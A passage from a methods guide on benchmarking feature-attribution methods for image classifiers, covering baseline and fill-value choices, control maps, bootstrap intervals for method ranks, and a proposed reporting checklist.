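The researcher runs integrated gradients from three baselines, a black image, the average colour and a blurred copy, and uses the same three as fill values in the test. Each network then has nine average scores. If each baseline does best only with its own fill value, the scores mostly reflect the match between baseline and fill. If one baseline leads with all three fill values, the result is much more convincing. The researcher should publish all nine scores and decide in advance how to combine them, for example by taking their mean. Occlusion and RISE also need a value for hidden pixels, and using the average colour for both allows a direct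 comparison with integrated gradients from that baseline.

The two controls are a random map and a map that marks only the centre of the photograph. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of extremely large images, includes both. One of its measures is roughly the chance that a map ranks a pixel inside the target above one outside it. The random map scored 0.50, as expected, but the centre map scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on three sets of images. A method that scored 0.70 on those sets would barely beat a map that uses no information from the model.

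#### Intervals for ranks

A ranking looks more certain than it is, so each rank needs an interval. The bootstrap provides one without more passes through the model. The researcher draws 200 photographs at random from the subset, allowing repeats, and ranks the methods on that sample. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of each method's ranks as its interval.

For example, suppose three methods average 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.20. With 200 photographs, the method with 0.30 beats the one with 0.29 in only about 76% of the draws, so both get a rank interval of 1st to 2nd. The method with 0.25 is almost always 3rd. With 2,000 photographs and the same averages, the top method would rank first in about 99% of the draws.

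These intervals reflect only the variation that comes from the choice of photographs. Four networks are too few to support a claim about networks in general, so the researcher should give the ranks for each network separately. The reruns with new seeds show how much of the remaining variation comes from random sampling within expected gradients and RISE.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in July 2026. They offer it as a proposal, since no wider group has adopted it. In brief, a study should state:

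1. The model and the exact output it explains.
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing, clipping or grouping before display.
3. The baseline, or the distribution of baselines and the number of samples from it.
4. What stands in for an absent feature.
5. The path and number of steps, or the sampling scheme and its size.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies with these settings.
7. The numerical error, number of samples or passes, random seeds and variance.
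8. Whether the attribution changes when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised.
9. At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric.
10. The known weaknesses that apply.

This is enough to reproduce a single attribution, and many published studies would not meet this standard. It is less useful for detecting selection, because a researcher who tries five baselines can satisfy the third item by accurately describing only the best one, and the expected lead of 1.16 $s$ remains.

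The checklist's own examples also have gaps. One describes integrated gradients on an image classifier with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, and gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the fill value. Another explains a credit model with 1,000 reference records and reports no sampling error because the calculation is exact. It is exact only for those records, and a different draw would give slightly different scores.

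A large comparison should therefore add six items:

1. **Everything tried.** List every baseline, setting and metric that the researchers ran, including in the pilot, and say when they chose the ones they report.
2. **Methods left out.** Name each method that they dropped or ran with reduced settings, and give the reason. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* marks the missing maps in its picture galleries, which takes very little space.
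3. **Inputs.** Say how they drew the sample, how many inputs each filter removed, and how many remain behind every average.
4. **Computing.** Give the passes and running time for each method, with the hardware and batch size. The same paper prints the number of forward passes under each map.
5. **The metric's settings.** State the fill value, the number of features removed at each stage and the order of removal.
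6. **Uncertainty in the comparison.** Give intervals for the ranks and for the differences between methods on the same inputs, with a correction for the number of comparisons. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* does this for the differences between its own method and 12 others.

For the design above, the entry on methods left out might read: "For each network, we ran occlusion and RISE on a random 200 of the 2,000 photographs, because running them on all 2,000 would have exceeded our budget. With 200 photographs, we would probably miss differences below 0.04."
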